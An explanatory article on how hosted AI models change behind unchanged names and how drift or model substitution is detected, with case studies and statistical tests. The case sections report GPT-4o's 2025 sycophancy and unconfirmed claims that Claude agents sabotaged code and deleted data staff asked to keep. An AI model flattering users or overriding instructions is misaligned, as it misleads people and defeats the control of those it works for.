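# Configuration drift and version substitution in deployed AI models: how they are detected and where detection fails

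## What a model name refers to and what can change behind it

A hosted AI model runs on its provider's machines. Customers use it over the internet, through either a chat application or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. They have no copy of the model, and each request identifies it by a name, such as `gpt-4o` or `deepseek-chat`. Companies build software on these models, researchers publish measurements of them, and some firms use them to help make decisions about job applicants and investments. Most of this work relies on the assumption that the same name will still refer to the same model next month.

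That assumption is less justified than the equivalent one for ordinary software. A security claim about a program can identify the exact file by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the file changes. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) argue in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that hosted models lack such an identifier. The name only directs a request to a service, which produces an answer using many parts that the provider changes on its own schedule. Those parts make up the configuration: the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), their numerical precision, the system prompt, filters, tools, routing, sampling settings, serving software and hardware.

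### The path of one request

When a developer's program sends a question to a model by name, the provider must first determine which version the name refers to. Many names are aliases, which the provider may point to newer versions as they appear. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) counts ten successive documented releases behind the alias `deepseek-chat` during the nineteen months that the Chinese developer DeepSeek kept it in service. Other names are snapshots, which often include a date and which the provider intends to keep fixed to one version.

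One name can also cover several models, with a router choosing between them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described GPT-5 in ChatGPT at launch as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them for each question. "Mini" versions took over once a user hit a usage limit. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as users' own switches between models, so the same question could be routed to a different model some weeks later under the same name. In the API, according to OpenAI, `gpt-5` referred only to the reasoning model.

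A provider can also choose which model answers a request based on the request's subject. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, monitors on the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex send traffic that looks like hacking to the less capable GPT-5.2. The developer can see in the request logs which model responded. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a request to its Claude model Opus 5 may go to the older Opus 4.8 if Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers flag it. The app then shows a notice and labels the answer with the model that gave it. In the API, this switching is off unless the customer configures it.

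The provider next adds its own text, such as a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the company revises the system prompt in its Claude apps from time to time and that these revisions do not apply to the API. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search off. Chats with search on use unpublished versions. The provider may also add search results and stored documents to the prompt, so changing its retrieval system changes what the model reads.

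An input filter may check all of this before the model answers. On Azure, Microsoft filters the OpenAI text models it hosts by default. The filters block prompts and answers that exceed a "medium" severity level for hate, violence, sexual content or self-harm, and customers can change the settings. Abraham and Bucknall note that OpenAI's own API does not have this default filter, so a model can behave differently at the two companies even if its weights are the same.

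Only now does the text reach the weights. The model reads it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the standard formula that turns the score $z_i$ of token $i$ into a probability:

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

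Here $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2 at $T = 1$, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to about 0.94 and 0.06, and raising it to 2 changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33. A log probability, or logprob, is the logarithm of the probability at $T = 1$, which in this example is about −0.22 for "yes" and −1.61 for "no". Some APIs return logprobs for the most likely tokens along with the text. These carry far more information than the single chosen word, since they show a shift from 0.80 to 0.79 that would be hard to detect from the words alone.

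Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, which saves memory and often makes the model run faster. A model with 70 billion weights takes about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits. The rounding slightly changes the scores, and therefore the probabilities. Inference hosts, companies that serve models developed by others, rarely publish the precision they use. Abraham and Bucknall looked at seven hosts and found that only Together AI did. It listed OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while its competitor Groq served the same weights without stating the precision.

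The service then draws one token from the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Besides setting the temperature, a provider can exclude the least likely tokens or apply a presence penalty, which lowers the score of any token that has already appeared. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study of how to detect substituted models, mentions one developer whose own endpoint (one address at which one provider serves one named model) applied a presence penalty of about 1.5. The same weights without the penalty would produce noticeably different prose. Serving software and hardware have smaller effects, but these are enough to make an unchanged model's logprobs vary between identical requests. Finally, an output filter may block the answer.

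### Drift, substitution and silence

Abraham and Bucknall sort these changes into three layers. The model layer covers new weights from further training, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) and quantization. The system layer covers everything around the weights: system prompts, classifiers, retrieval, tools, routing, tokenizers and the amount of computation per answer. The surface layer covers differences between a chatbot and the API of the same name, as well as a switch of models in the middle of a conversation. They point out that current AI rules mostly address the model layer, although many of the changes happen in the system layer.

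A layer locates a change. Whether the change breaks a promise, and whether anyone meant it to, takes a second set of terms.

| Term | What it covers | What it implies about intent |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration drift | Any difference between the configuration now running and the one that someone recorded, tested or announced, under an unchanged name | Nothing; routine maintenance is enough |
| Version substitution | A different model or version answers than the one the user named or paid for | Often a wish to cut costs, but overload or a safety rule can also be the reason |
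| Partial substitution | The other model answers only a fraction of requests | As for version substitution, though a small fraction also hides better |
| Silent update | A change that affects behaviour and that no public notice ties to a named version and a date | Nothing; the term is about disclosure |

Whether a change is a silent update depends on what the provider published, while the other terms depend on what the provider ran. OpenAI's rerouting of suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2 is a version substitution but not a silent update, because OpenAI disclosed it. A stricter safety filter added without notice is a silent update even if the weights are unchanged. Providers can also disclose a practice they previously hid. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic made Fable 5's hidden safeguards visible after complaints.

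Papers differ in what they assume about the provider's intent. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) start with a provider that bills for a large model but secretly runs a smaller one, a quantized one or one from another family, though they acknowledge that load balancing can have the same result. *AgentProv* (2026) adds the case of a thin wrapper that passes requests on to a freely available model. Ristea and Mavroudis instead take as their baseline a provider that maintains its service and considers the model the same throughout. They also consider a hostile variant, in which the provider changes the configuration and then tunes it to give the old answers to the questions an auditor is likely to ask. The provider's intent greatly affects what a test has to withstand, but no test determines that intent from the answers.

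The boundary between drift and substitution is not fully settled, especially for quantized models. Cai and colleagues count an 8-bit copy as a substitute, while *API-TAIL* treats 8-bit floating-point weights as an ordinary, honest way to serve a model and only 4-bit endpoints as a special case. Two auditors could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the customer got the model they paid for.

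Terminology also varies. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) uses "version drift" for the same model delivered differently and "product drift" for a model that the provider replaced, redirected or withdrew. Version drift corresponds to configuration drift with unchanged weights. Product drift includes both substitution and open retirement, where the old name stops working.

These changes differ from what machine-learning engineers usually call data drift, in which the inputs change but the model does not. If a customer-service bot's users start writing in Spanish, its error rate may rise even though its configuration hasn't changed. *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (2026) makes the same distinction between a shift in the prompts a frozen model receives and a deployment update that shifts how the model performs on given prompts. Either could lower the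 success rate on live traffic. The practical remedy is to test with a fixed set of prompts, because users cannot cause a change in the pattern of answers to the same prompts.

### Three comparisons

People who ask whether "the model" has changed want one of three things, and Ristea and Mavroudis describe a workflow for each.

Developers and researchers mostly need to compare the same endpoint at two times. A developer wants to know whether last night's failures came from her own code or from the provider. A researcher wants to know why a second team got a different result from the same model name. The original finding may have been wrong, the methods may differ, or the configuration may have changed, and the name doesn't show which. Both need a stored sample of answers collected before anyone suspected a change.

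Auditors and regulators need to compare an evaluated model with the released one. An auditor may test and certify a model before its public release, but the certificate is useful only if the public gets the same model. New York City requires employers to commission bias audits of AI hiring tools, and Facchini notes that an audit result serves as evidence for up to a year, whatever the provider changes in the meantime. Unless the auditor kept her own record of the model's answers, the company under audit holds the only reference for comparison.

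The third comparison is between the same model at two hosts. It matters to anyone who chose a model based on published tests and then bought it from a cheaper host, or who uses OpenAI's models through Azure for legal reasons. If the weights are public, the buyer can run a trusted copy as a reference model, which gives them a better means of checking than the other comparisons do. This comparison also has to allow for the most legitimate differences, since two honest hosts may choose different settings.

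### How a test decides

Because models pick their words partly at random, two different answers to the same prompt don't prove that the model has changed, so every method has to compare patterns over many answers. Suppose an auditor knows from long observation that a model answers a certain question "yes" half the time, and she asks an endpoint that question 20 times. Her null hypothesis, the assumption she keeps until the data contradict it, is that nothing has changed. Cai and colleagues write the general version as $P_{\text{actual}}(y|x) = P_{\text{spec}}(y|x)$, meaning that for every prompt $x$, the endpoint gives each answer $y$ with the same probability as the model it advertises.

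She decides to report a change if she counts 5 or fewer yeses, or 15 or more. An unchanged model will produce such a count by chance in about 4% of audits, which is her false-alarm rate. If the provider has switched to a model that answers yes four times in five, she will detect the change in about 80% of audits, which is the power of her test against that change. If she counts 16 yeses, she can also report a p-value of about 0.012, the chance that an unchanged model's count is at least that far from ten.

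Moving the limits to increase power also increases false alarms, so researchers often report the AUC, which does not depend on where the limits are set. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen audit of the changed model looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen audit of the unchanged one, counting ties as half. It is 0.96 here, on a scale where a useless test scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

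Partial substitution ruins these figures. If $\rho$ stands for the share of requests that the other model answers, the auditor sees a mixture:

$$P_{\text{mixed}}(y|x) = (1-\rho)\,P_{\text{spec}}(y|x) + \rho\,P_{\text{alt}}(y|x)$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, the endpoint returns yes 53% of the time instead of 50%. Power drops to about 5%, hardly more than the false-alarm rate, and the AUC drops to 0.51. Asking more questions increases power. In one of *API-TAIL*'s settings, where an older release answered a tenth of the requests, the test's power rose from 0.33 with 200 requests to 0.62 with 400.

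Legitimate differences in how hosts serve a model can also cause false alarms. Suppose a host serves exactly the right weights but adds a default system prompt, and the model now says yes 60% of the time. Under her rule, the auditor would wrongly accuse this host in about 13% of audits. She can reduce that to about 5% by moving her limits to 4 and 16, but then she catches the real substitute only 63% of the time. *API-TAIL* bases its test on a composite null, a null hypothesis that covers many legitimate ways of serving the same model. It requires a false-alarm rate of at most 10% at every honest endpoint in the trial, and the highest rate among the 26 ordinary ones was 6.9%. This tolerance doesn't suit a developer who monitors her own endpoint for any change, because she wants to detect a new system prompt.

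## Documented cases of changed models

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 had got worse, and a paper seemed to prove it. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) sent the same prompts to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 in OpenAI's API. They used the default system prompt and a temperature of 0.1 to keep randomness low.

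| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | What differed in the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a number is prime | 84.0% correct | 51.1% correct | In June, one-word answers without any working |
| Count "happy numbers" in a range, an arithmetic exercise | 83.6% correct | 35.2% correct | The same |
| Respond to questions a model should refuse | 21.0% answered | 5.0% answered | Refusals became shorter and gave no reasons |
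| Give an opinion in a survey | 97.6% answered | 22.1% answered | In June, refusals to take a view on subjective questions |
| Write code that runs exactly as sent | 52.0% | 10.0% | In June, formatting marks around the code |
| The same code with the extra text removed | 52.0% | 70.0% | None of the marks remained |
| Answer questions by searching Wikipedia through a software agent | 1.2% correct | 37.8% correct | In March, some correct answers in a format the agent couldn't read |
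| US medical licensing exam | 86.6% correct | 82.4% correct | 12.2% of the answers changed |

GPT-3.5 often moved the other way. Its accuracy on prime numbers, for example, rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Between the two dates, 27% of its answers to an opinion survey also changed. When Chen and colleagues ran each snapshot twice, only 2.8% of answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June one, so chance can't account for most of the change.

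The prime number test got the most attention. The paper's first version tested only primes, and Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy on them had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* repeated the test with 500 composite numbers and found that the March version called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. On a test of only primes, this change looks like a collapse in ability. Chen and colleagues added composites in a revision that, according to AI as Normal Technology, answered this criticism. In the revised test, the June version called nearly 99% of the numbers composite, which explains its score of close to one half.

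The March version's 84% is harder to reconcile with the newsletter's conclusion that all the versions were equally bad at this. The difference probably comes from the choice of composites. The newsletter excluded every number with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than nine in ten of which have a factor that small. The March version worked through easy cases, for example by identifying 16,450 as even, and the June version no longer did.

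The objection about code is stronger. The June version wrapped its programs in formatting marks that a chat window displays as a box but that stop the code from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, the June code was better than the March code. They still count the change as a failure because the prompt had asked for code only. In the Wikipedia task, formatting may instead explain part of the apparent improvement, because the agent could finally read the answers.

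The newsletter AI as Normal Technology concludes that the paper shows a change in behaviour but no loss of capability. Capability comes from the long initial training, which a company doesn't repeat, while the cheaper fine-tuning that follows can bring out an ability or suppress it. That is a fair reading of the results. But as the newsletter points out, the distinction helps developers very little, because a product built around the old answers breaks either way.

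Both snapshots had names and dates, so a developer who had specified the March one would have kept it until OpenAI withdrew it. A developer using an alias would have moved to the June version without changing any code.

### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

Chen and colleagues could measure the difference between two versions, but OpenAI had not explained what caused it. Two years later, OpenAI published an explanation of a change in a different model. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a newly trained GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

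OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to its training. OpenAI scores a model's trial answers with several reward signals and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it alone.

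The model did well in OpenAI's standard tests before launch, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reaction over the testers'. It later called this the wrong decision.

VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports of excessive flattery before the rollback. OpenAI says its monitoring and user feedback had made the problem clear by Sunday, April 27, three days after the rollout began. That night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT users had therefore used three configurations of GPT-4o in less than a week without changing any settings. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

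OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes contained too little information. This was one of five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since the model's launch in May 2024.

### Grok's instructions in 2025

A provider can change a model's answers much faster by editing its instructions than by training it. xAI's chatbot Grok replies publicly to posts on the social network X, and three changes to its instructions became scandals in 2025.

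In February, users found that Grok's search instructions told it to ignore sources that described Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change. He said that an employee had made it believing it would help, and that xAI reversed it once users reported it (The Decoder, 2025). He also called the change unapproved and blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*).

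In May 2025, Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts, including a picture of a dog. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) credits New York Times reporter Aric Toler with first documenting this on May 14. xAI's statement, quoted by Gizmodo, dates the change to about 3:15 that morning, so the discovery took less than a day. On the evening of May 15, xAI explained that somebody had changed Grok's prompt to require a particular answer on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), that person had bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes. xAI did not say who it was. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

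These measures didn't prevent the third case. Late on July 7, xAI updated code that fed into Grok, and the update restored instructions that the company had meant to retire. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot. Musk first said that Grok had been too willing to follow users' prompts, but xAI later blamed the code. Because the failure didn't require an edit to the main system prompt, a company that reviews only edits to that prompt could miss a similar failure.

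### Claude's serving bugs in August and September 2025

People caught Grok's strange replies quickly, partly because anyone on X could read them. Anthropic took weeks to find three faults in the software that serves Claude, because most answers remained normal. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the faults in detail.

The first fault was in the routing. From August 5, Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming feature that would let the model read a million tokens at once. This initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers raised the share, which peaked at 16% for one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Some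 were affected much more than others, because once a user's message had gone to a wrong server, the next one was likely to go there too.

The share of requests sent to the wrong server also depended on where customers accessed the model. It peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A tester who sent 100 independent requests to Sonnet 4 while the overall share was 0.8% would have had about a 45% chance of never reaching a wrong server. At Bedrock's peak, the chance would have been about 84%.

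On August 25, a faulty setting on some of Anthropic's servers began giving high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. An answer to an English question might contain a Thai word, and generated code might contain obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

The third fault came from new code for choosing tokens. Anthropic's software computed probabilities at 16-bit precision, but the compiler (the program that translates code into machine instructions) moved some of the steps to 32-bit. Two steps could then identify different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token could be dropped. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2, losing "yes" reverses its answer. Anthropic had added a workaround for one form of this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed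 the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. This exposed a second bug, in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on how many requests a server processed together and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it had also affected some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests.

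Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Its benchmarks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so it could still answer a test question correctly. Privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. Because the three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, the complaints didn't point to one cause. When complaints surged on August 29, nobody at Anthropic immediately connected them with the traffic change made that day.

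On September 9, Willison (2025) noted that Anthropic's status page described the Sonnet 4 problem as affecting "a small percentage" of requests. In its September 17 postmortem, Anthropic reported that the share had peaked at 16%. Customers who relied on the earlier notice would have had little idea how likely the fault was to have affected their work. The repair also changed the configuration slightly, because Anthropic replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact calculation. It warned that a few users might want to readjust their sampling settings.

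### Claude Code in spring 2026

Complaints about Claude Code rose again in March 2026. On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed them to three changes in the software around the model. The API had not changed, so no test of the API alone would have detected the problem.

Anthropic made the first change on March 4, when it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium because long periods of thinking made the program seem frozen. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the program. Most users kept the new default, but many said the tool had become less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

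On March 26, Anthropic introduced a bug in Claude Code. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to make the restart quicker. Instead, it deleted the reasoning at every later turn as well. The model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

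The last change was a line Anthropic added to the system prompt on April 16. It limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During its investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

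According to InfoQ (2026), the company did not catch the problems earlier because staff used different builds of the program from customers, the deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and the tests were too narrow. An unrelated change in how the program displayed the model's thinking also hid the bug from most of the staff who did try the public version.

Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files from Claude Code, which contained 234,760 tool calls. According to InfoQ, she found that the model had moved from researching a problem first to editing code first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Her files included sessions from before the trouble started, so she could compare the model's earlier and later behaviour instead of relying on an impression. The symptoms she reported largely match the explanation in Anthropic's postmortem, although the postmortem doesn't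 verify all her claims.

### Announced switches between models

Providers also replace one model with another on purpose and tell their customers. They reroute flagged requests to GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.8 for safety, and ChatGPT switches to "mini" versions at usage limits to save capacity. If the provider labels the answer or logs the switch, a user can detect it without statistics.

Customers may object to safeguards even when the provider discloses them. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* reports that some users balked at the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable 5 when it came out in June 2026. While Anthropic still hid some of those safeguards, a customer could get a worse answer without notice and have no easy way to tell whether a safeguard or a fault had caused it.

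### Complaints that no provider has confirmed

In all these incidents the provider admitted a change, but users often suspect that a company secretly makes its model worse to save money. In 2023 many thought OpenAI was doing this to GPT-4. OpenAI denied it, and AI as Normal Technology reports that Zaharia didn't claim his paper showed it. Sceptics attributed the suspicion to people noticing more of a model's limits the longer they use it. Anthropic said in 2025 that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. None of the confirmed incidents contradicts these denials, but outsiders can't directly verify them, and a company that secretly cut quality would have little reason to publish a postmortem.

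The Decoder cites tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspects further training or some other control, which is plausible, but xAI hasn't confirmed it.

The newest dispute dates from November 2026. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) covers a wave of claims that Claude secretly sabotages work on other AI models, or work that conflicts with Anthropic's views. An image-model developer known as Astropulse said that a model Claude had helped him build still drew broken pictures after 24,000 training steps, while one built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon drew clean ones after 4,000. Jake Kozloski, head of the matchmaking company Keeper, published work logs in which Claude's agents removed members' skin-tone preferences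 although his staff had asked to keep them. Anthropic denies the sabotage claims.

The evidence from Astropulse and Kozloski can't show that Anthropic changed anything, because neither man compared the same Claude model at two dates. Astropulse compared one project from each model, and ordinary mistakes could explain the gap. Kozloski found the changes by asking Gemini to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code, which is a leading question. His logs are more informative because they record an agent deleting the preferences after Claude had told an engineer that they would stay. If the logs are accurate, Keeper has a serious complaint about how the model behaved, but an unchanged model can also disobey its instructions.

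Vague complaints are still worth investigating. Anthropic's engineers initially found the reports of August 2025 and March 2026 hard to distinguish from the usual complaints, but both times real faults had caused many of them. The confirmed cases are also a skewed sample, because most come from popular products whose users complained loudly enough to get an answer. Researchers have found other changes by continuously monitoring endpoints and auditing resellers.

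| Case | Layer | Did the provider intend it? | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March to June 2023 | Model, probably fine-tuning | New version intended; reasons for the differences unknown | Researchers compared two snapshots |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Model | Update intended, flattery not | User feedback and OpenAI's monitoring, within three days |
| Grok, February 2025 | System: search instructions | An employee did; xAI says it had not approved the change | Users found the instruction |
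| Grok, May 2025 | System: prompt | Someone did, without authorization | Public replies, within a day |
| Grok, July 2025 | System: code that brought back old instructions | Update intended, old instructions not | Public replies; offline after 16 hours |
| Claude, August to September 2025 | System: routing and token selection | No | User complaints, then an investigation lasting weeks |
| Claude Code, March 4, 2026 | System: reasoning effort | Yes, and announced | Notice in the program; users objected |
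| Claude Code, March 26, 2026 | System: handling of old reasoning | Deletion intended once, not at every turn | User complaints; fixed after 15 days |
| Claude Code, April 16, 2026 | System: prompt | Shorter answers intended, worse code not | Broader tests during the investigation |
| Safety switches to GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.8 | System: routing | Yes, and disclosed | Request logs or a notice in the app |
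| GPT-5 "mini" versions at usage limits | System: routing | Yes, and disclosed | OpenAI's system card |

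## Version names, hashes and change records

Whoever runs a service can find drift most easily, because they can compare its current configuration with an earlier record. A provider can do this for its whole stack, but a company that builds a product on another firm's model can do it only for its own parts, such as prompts and filters.

### Comparing a running service with its record

The comparison needs a manifest, a file that lists each component of the configuration and its exact state when someone tested or approved the configuration. The list can start with the system layer that Abraham and Bucknall describe, from system prompts to tokenizers. The operator then adds the weights, their precision, the sampling settings, the serving software and the hardware.

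The manifest can hold the value of a short setting, such as the temperature, but for a large file it holds a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 64-character code even for a 140-gigabyte file of weights, and nobody has found a practical way to make two different files with the same code.

The operator can also give the whole configuration one code. If $h$ is the hash function and $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are the entries in the manifest, that code is

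$$H = h\big(h(c_1)\,\|\,h(c_2)\,\|\cdots\|\,h(c_n)\big)$$

where $\|$ means joining codes end to end. A change to any entry changes $H$, so comparing $H$ shows whether anything on the list is different, and comparing the entries shows what. The entries need a fixed order and format. Otherwise the same settings, written down in another order, would produce a new code and a false alarm.

Ristea and Mavroudis point to two practices that software developers already use. Lockfiles record the exact version of every library a program depends on, and reproducible builds ensure that the same source code always compiles to a bit-for-bit identical program. Without reproducible builds, two compilers can turn the same source into different programs. An AI operator should therefore hash the compiled serving software, not just record its source version.

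Suppose a company runs an open model for customer service and approves a configuration on June 1. Its input filter scores each message for harm from 0 to 1 and blocks any that score 0.80 or more. On June 9 an engineer lowers this threshold to 0.60. That night, a scheduled program compares the state of the running servers with the manifest. The hashes in this example are invented and cut to four characters.

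| Component | Recorded June 1 | Running June 9 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 9c41 | 9c41 | Same |
| Precision | 16-bit | 16-bit | Same |
| System prompt | e07b | e07b | Same |
| Filter model | 52da | 52da | Same |
| Filter threshold | 0.80 | 0.60 | **Changed** |
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.7 | Same |
| Serving software | b318 | b318 | Same |

The program reports one difference. It didn't sample anything, so there is no power or false-alarm rate to calculate. Suppose the company receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 150 score at least 0.80 and another 400 score between 0.60 and 0.80. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.60 increases the number of blocked messages from 150 to 550 a day. A check of the weights alone would miss this change. An outsider who sent 100 typical messages would expect five or six refusals instead of one or two, and could easily attribute the difference to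 chance.

A hash doesn't show how large a change is. Correcting a typo in the system prompt and replacing the whole prompt both appear as "changed", so the operator should keep the old text as well as its hash.

More seriously, a matching record doesn't mean that the service works. If the approved serving software contains a bug, its hash will still match at every check. Anthropic's token-selection fault of 2025 depended partly on how many requests a server was processing together, which changes from moment to moment and which few people would think to list in a manifest. A manifest would have recorded Anthropic's rewrite of the token-selection code in August 2025 as a planned update, but the hash would not have shown that the rewrite, intended as a repair, had exposed a bug.

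The comparison also misses changes to anything not on the list. Grok's retired instructions came back in July 2025 through code that fed into the chatbot, so a manifest that covered only the main system prompt would have matched throughout. If the model in the customer-service example also reads help articles from a shared folder, anyone who edits an article changes the model's answers, but the table above stays the same.

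A complete list must also match what is running. A server can keep using an old threshold in memory after somebody edits the settings file, so the program has to query the live process. The list also has to cover the router. Anthropic misrouted requests for Sonnet 4 to servers it had set up for a different purpose, and each of those servers could still have matched its own record.

A company that builds on a hosted model can hash its own prompt but not the model's weights, so its change record can identify the weights only by the model name it calls. That entry is reliable only if the provider keeps the same weights under that name.

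### Aliases and snapshots

Ristea and Mavroudis formally define a stable name. They write $r(i;c)$ for the configuration that a name $i$ leads to in circumstances $c$, such as a certain date, region or account. The name is stable over a set of circumstances $C$ if $r(i;c)$ is the same configuration for every $c$ in $C$. They call a safety claim "bound" if the name it uses is stable across the circumstances in which people will rely on the claim. An unbound claim may be true of the tested system, but later readers can't tell which system that was.

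An alias for an AI model behaves like a branch in Git, a tool that programmers use to track versions of their code. A branch is a name that moves to the newest version by design. A snapshot is closer to a Git tag, which marks one version by convention, though its owner can still move it. The snapshot stays fixed only as long as the provider keeps its promise not to change it. A Git commit hash can't move, because Git computes it from the content.

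The history of `deepseek-chat` shows how far an alias can move. DeepSeek's *Change Log* lists these ten releases behind the name over about nineteen months:

| Date | Version | What DeepSeek reported |
|---|---|---|
| May 17, 2024 | V2-0517 | Score for following instructions up from 63.9% to 77.6% |
| June 28, 2024 | V2-0628 | Score on the MATH test up from 55.0% to 71.0% |
| September 5, 2024 | V2.5 | Merger of the chat and coding models |
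| December 10, 2024 | V2.5-1210 | Score on MATH-500 up from 74.8% to 82.8% |
| December 26, 2024 | V3 | New model, same API |
| March 24, 2025 | V3-0324 | Score on the AIME math contest up from 39.6% to 59.4% |
| August 21, 2025 | V3.1 | One model with a thinking and a non-thinking mode; the alias gets the latter |
| September 22, 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Less mixing of Chinese and English |
| September 29, 2025 | V3.2-Exp | No details of behaviour |
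| December 1, 2025 | V3.2 | No details of behaviour |

A researcher who tested the model's math in early June 2024 and again in July would have found its score about 16 percentage points higher under the same name. The time between releases ranged from one week to five months, so no fixed retesting schedule would have matched them. DeepSeek listed a date and version for every release, so none was a silent update. But none of the ten entries lists a dated model name that customers could use to stay on the old version.

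DeepSeek also kept the name in use after those ten releases. In April 2026 it pointed the name at the non-thinking mode of V4-Flash and scheduled the name's discontinuation for July 24. The replacement names look more precise, but DeepSeek has changed the models behind them just as freely. On July 31 it put a retrained model behind `deepseek-v4-flash`. On September 10 it retired that model and temporarily routed requests for `deepseek-v4-flash` to V4.1 Flash. It introduced `deepseek-flash` for the new model and upgraded the model behind that name on October 17.

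Change records can contain mistakes too. In its entry for January 20, 2025, DeepSeek introduces `deepseek-reasoner` as its new model R1, then says in the next sentence that developers can use the same name to call V3. This looks like a copying error, but a developer relying only on the log would have had to guess which model the name called.

Other providers' policies vary. According to the *model versions* page of Google's cloud documentation, an auto-updated Gemini alias always points to the latest stable model. In May 2026, OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API but kept the model's name. OpenAI's *Changelog* states that the alias `gpt-5.6` points to `gpt-5.6-sol`, the strongest of three models in that family.

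OpenAI promises that snapshots keep a model's performance and behaviour consistent. But *GPT-6 Astra*, the developer page for its flagship model, lists only one name under snapshots and aliases, the undated `gpt-6-astra`. The page calls this the default snapshot, but the name doesn't show whether OpenAI could later point it to a different version. OpenAI's *Deprecations* also lists `gpt-5.2-chat-latest` under "model snapshots", although "latest" normally marks a name that gets pointed to newer versions.

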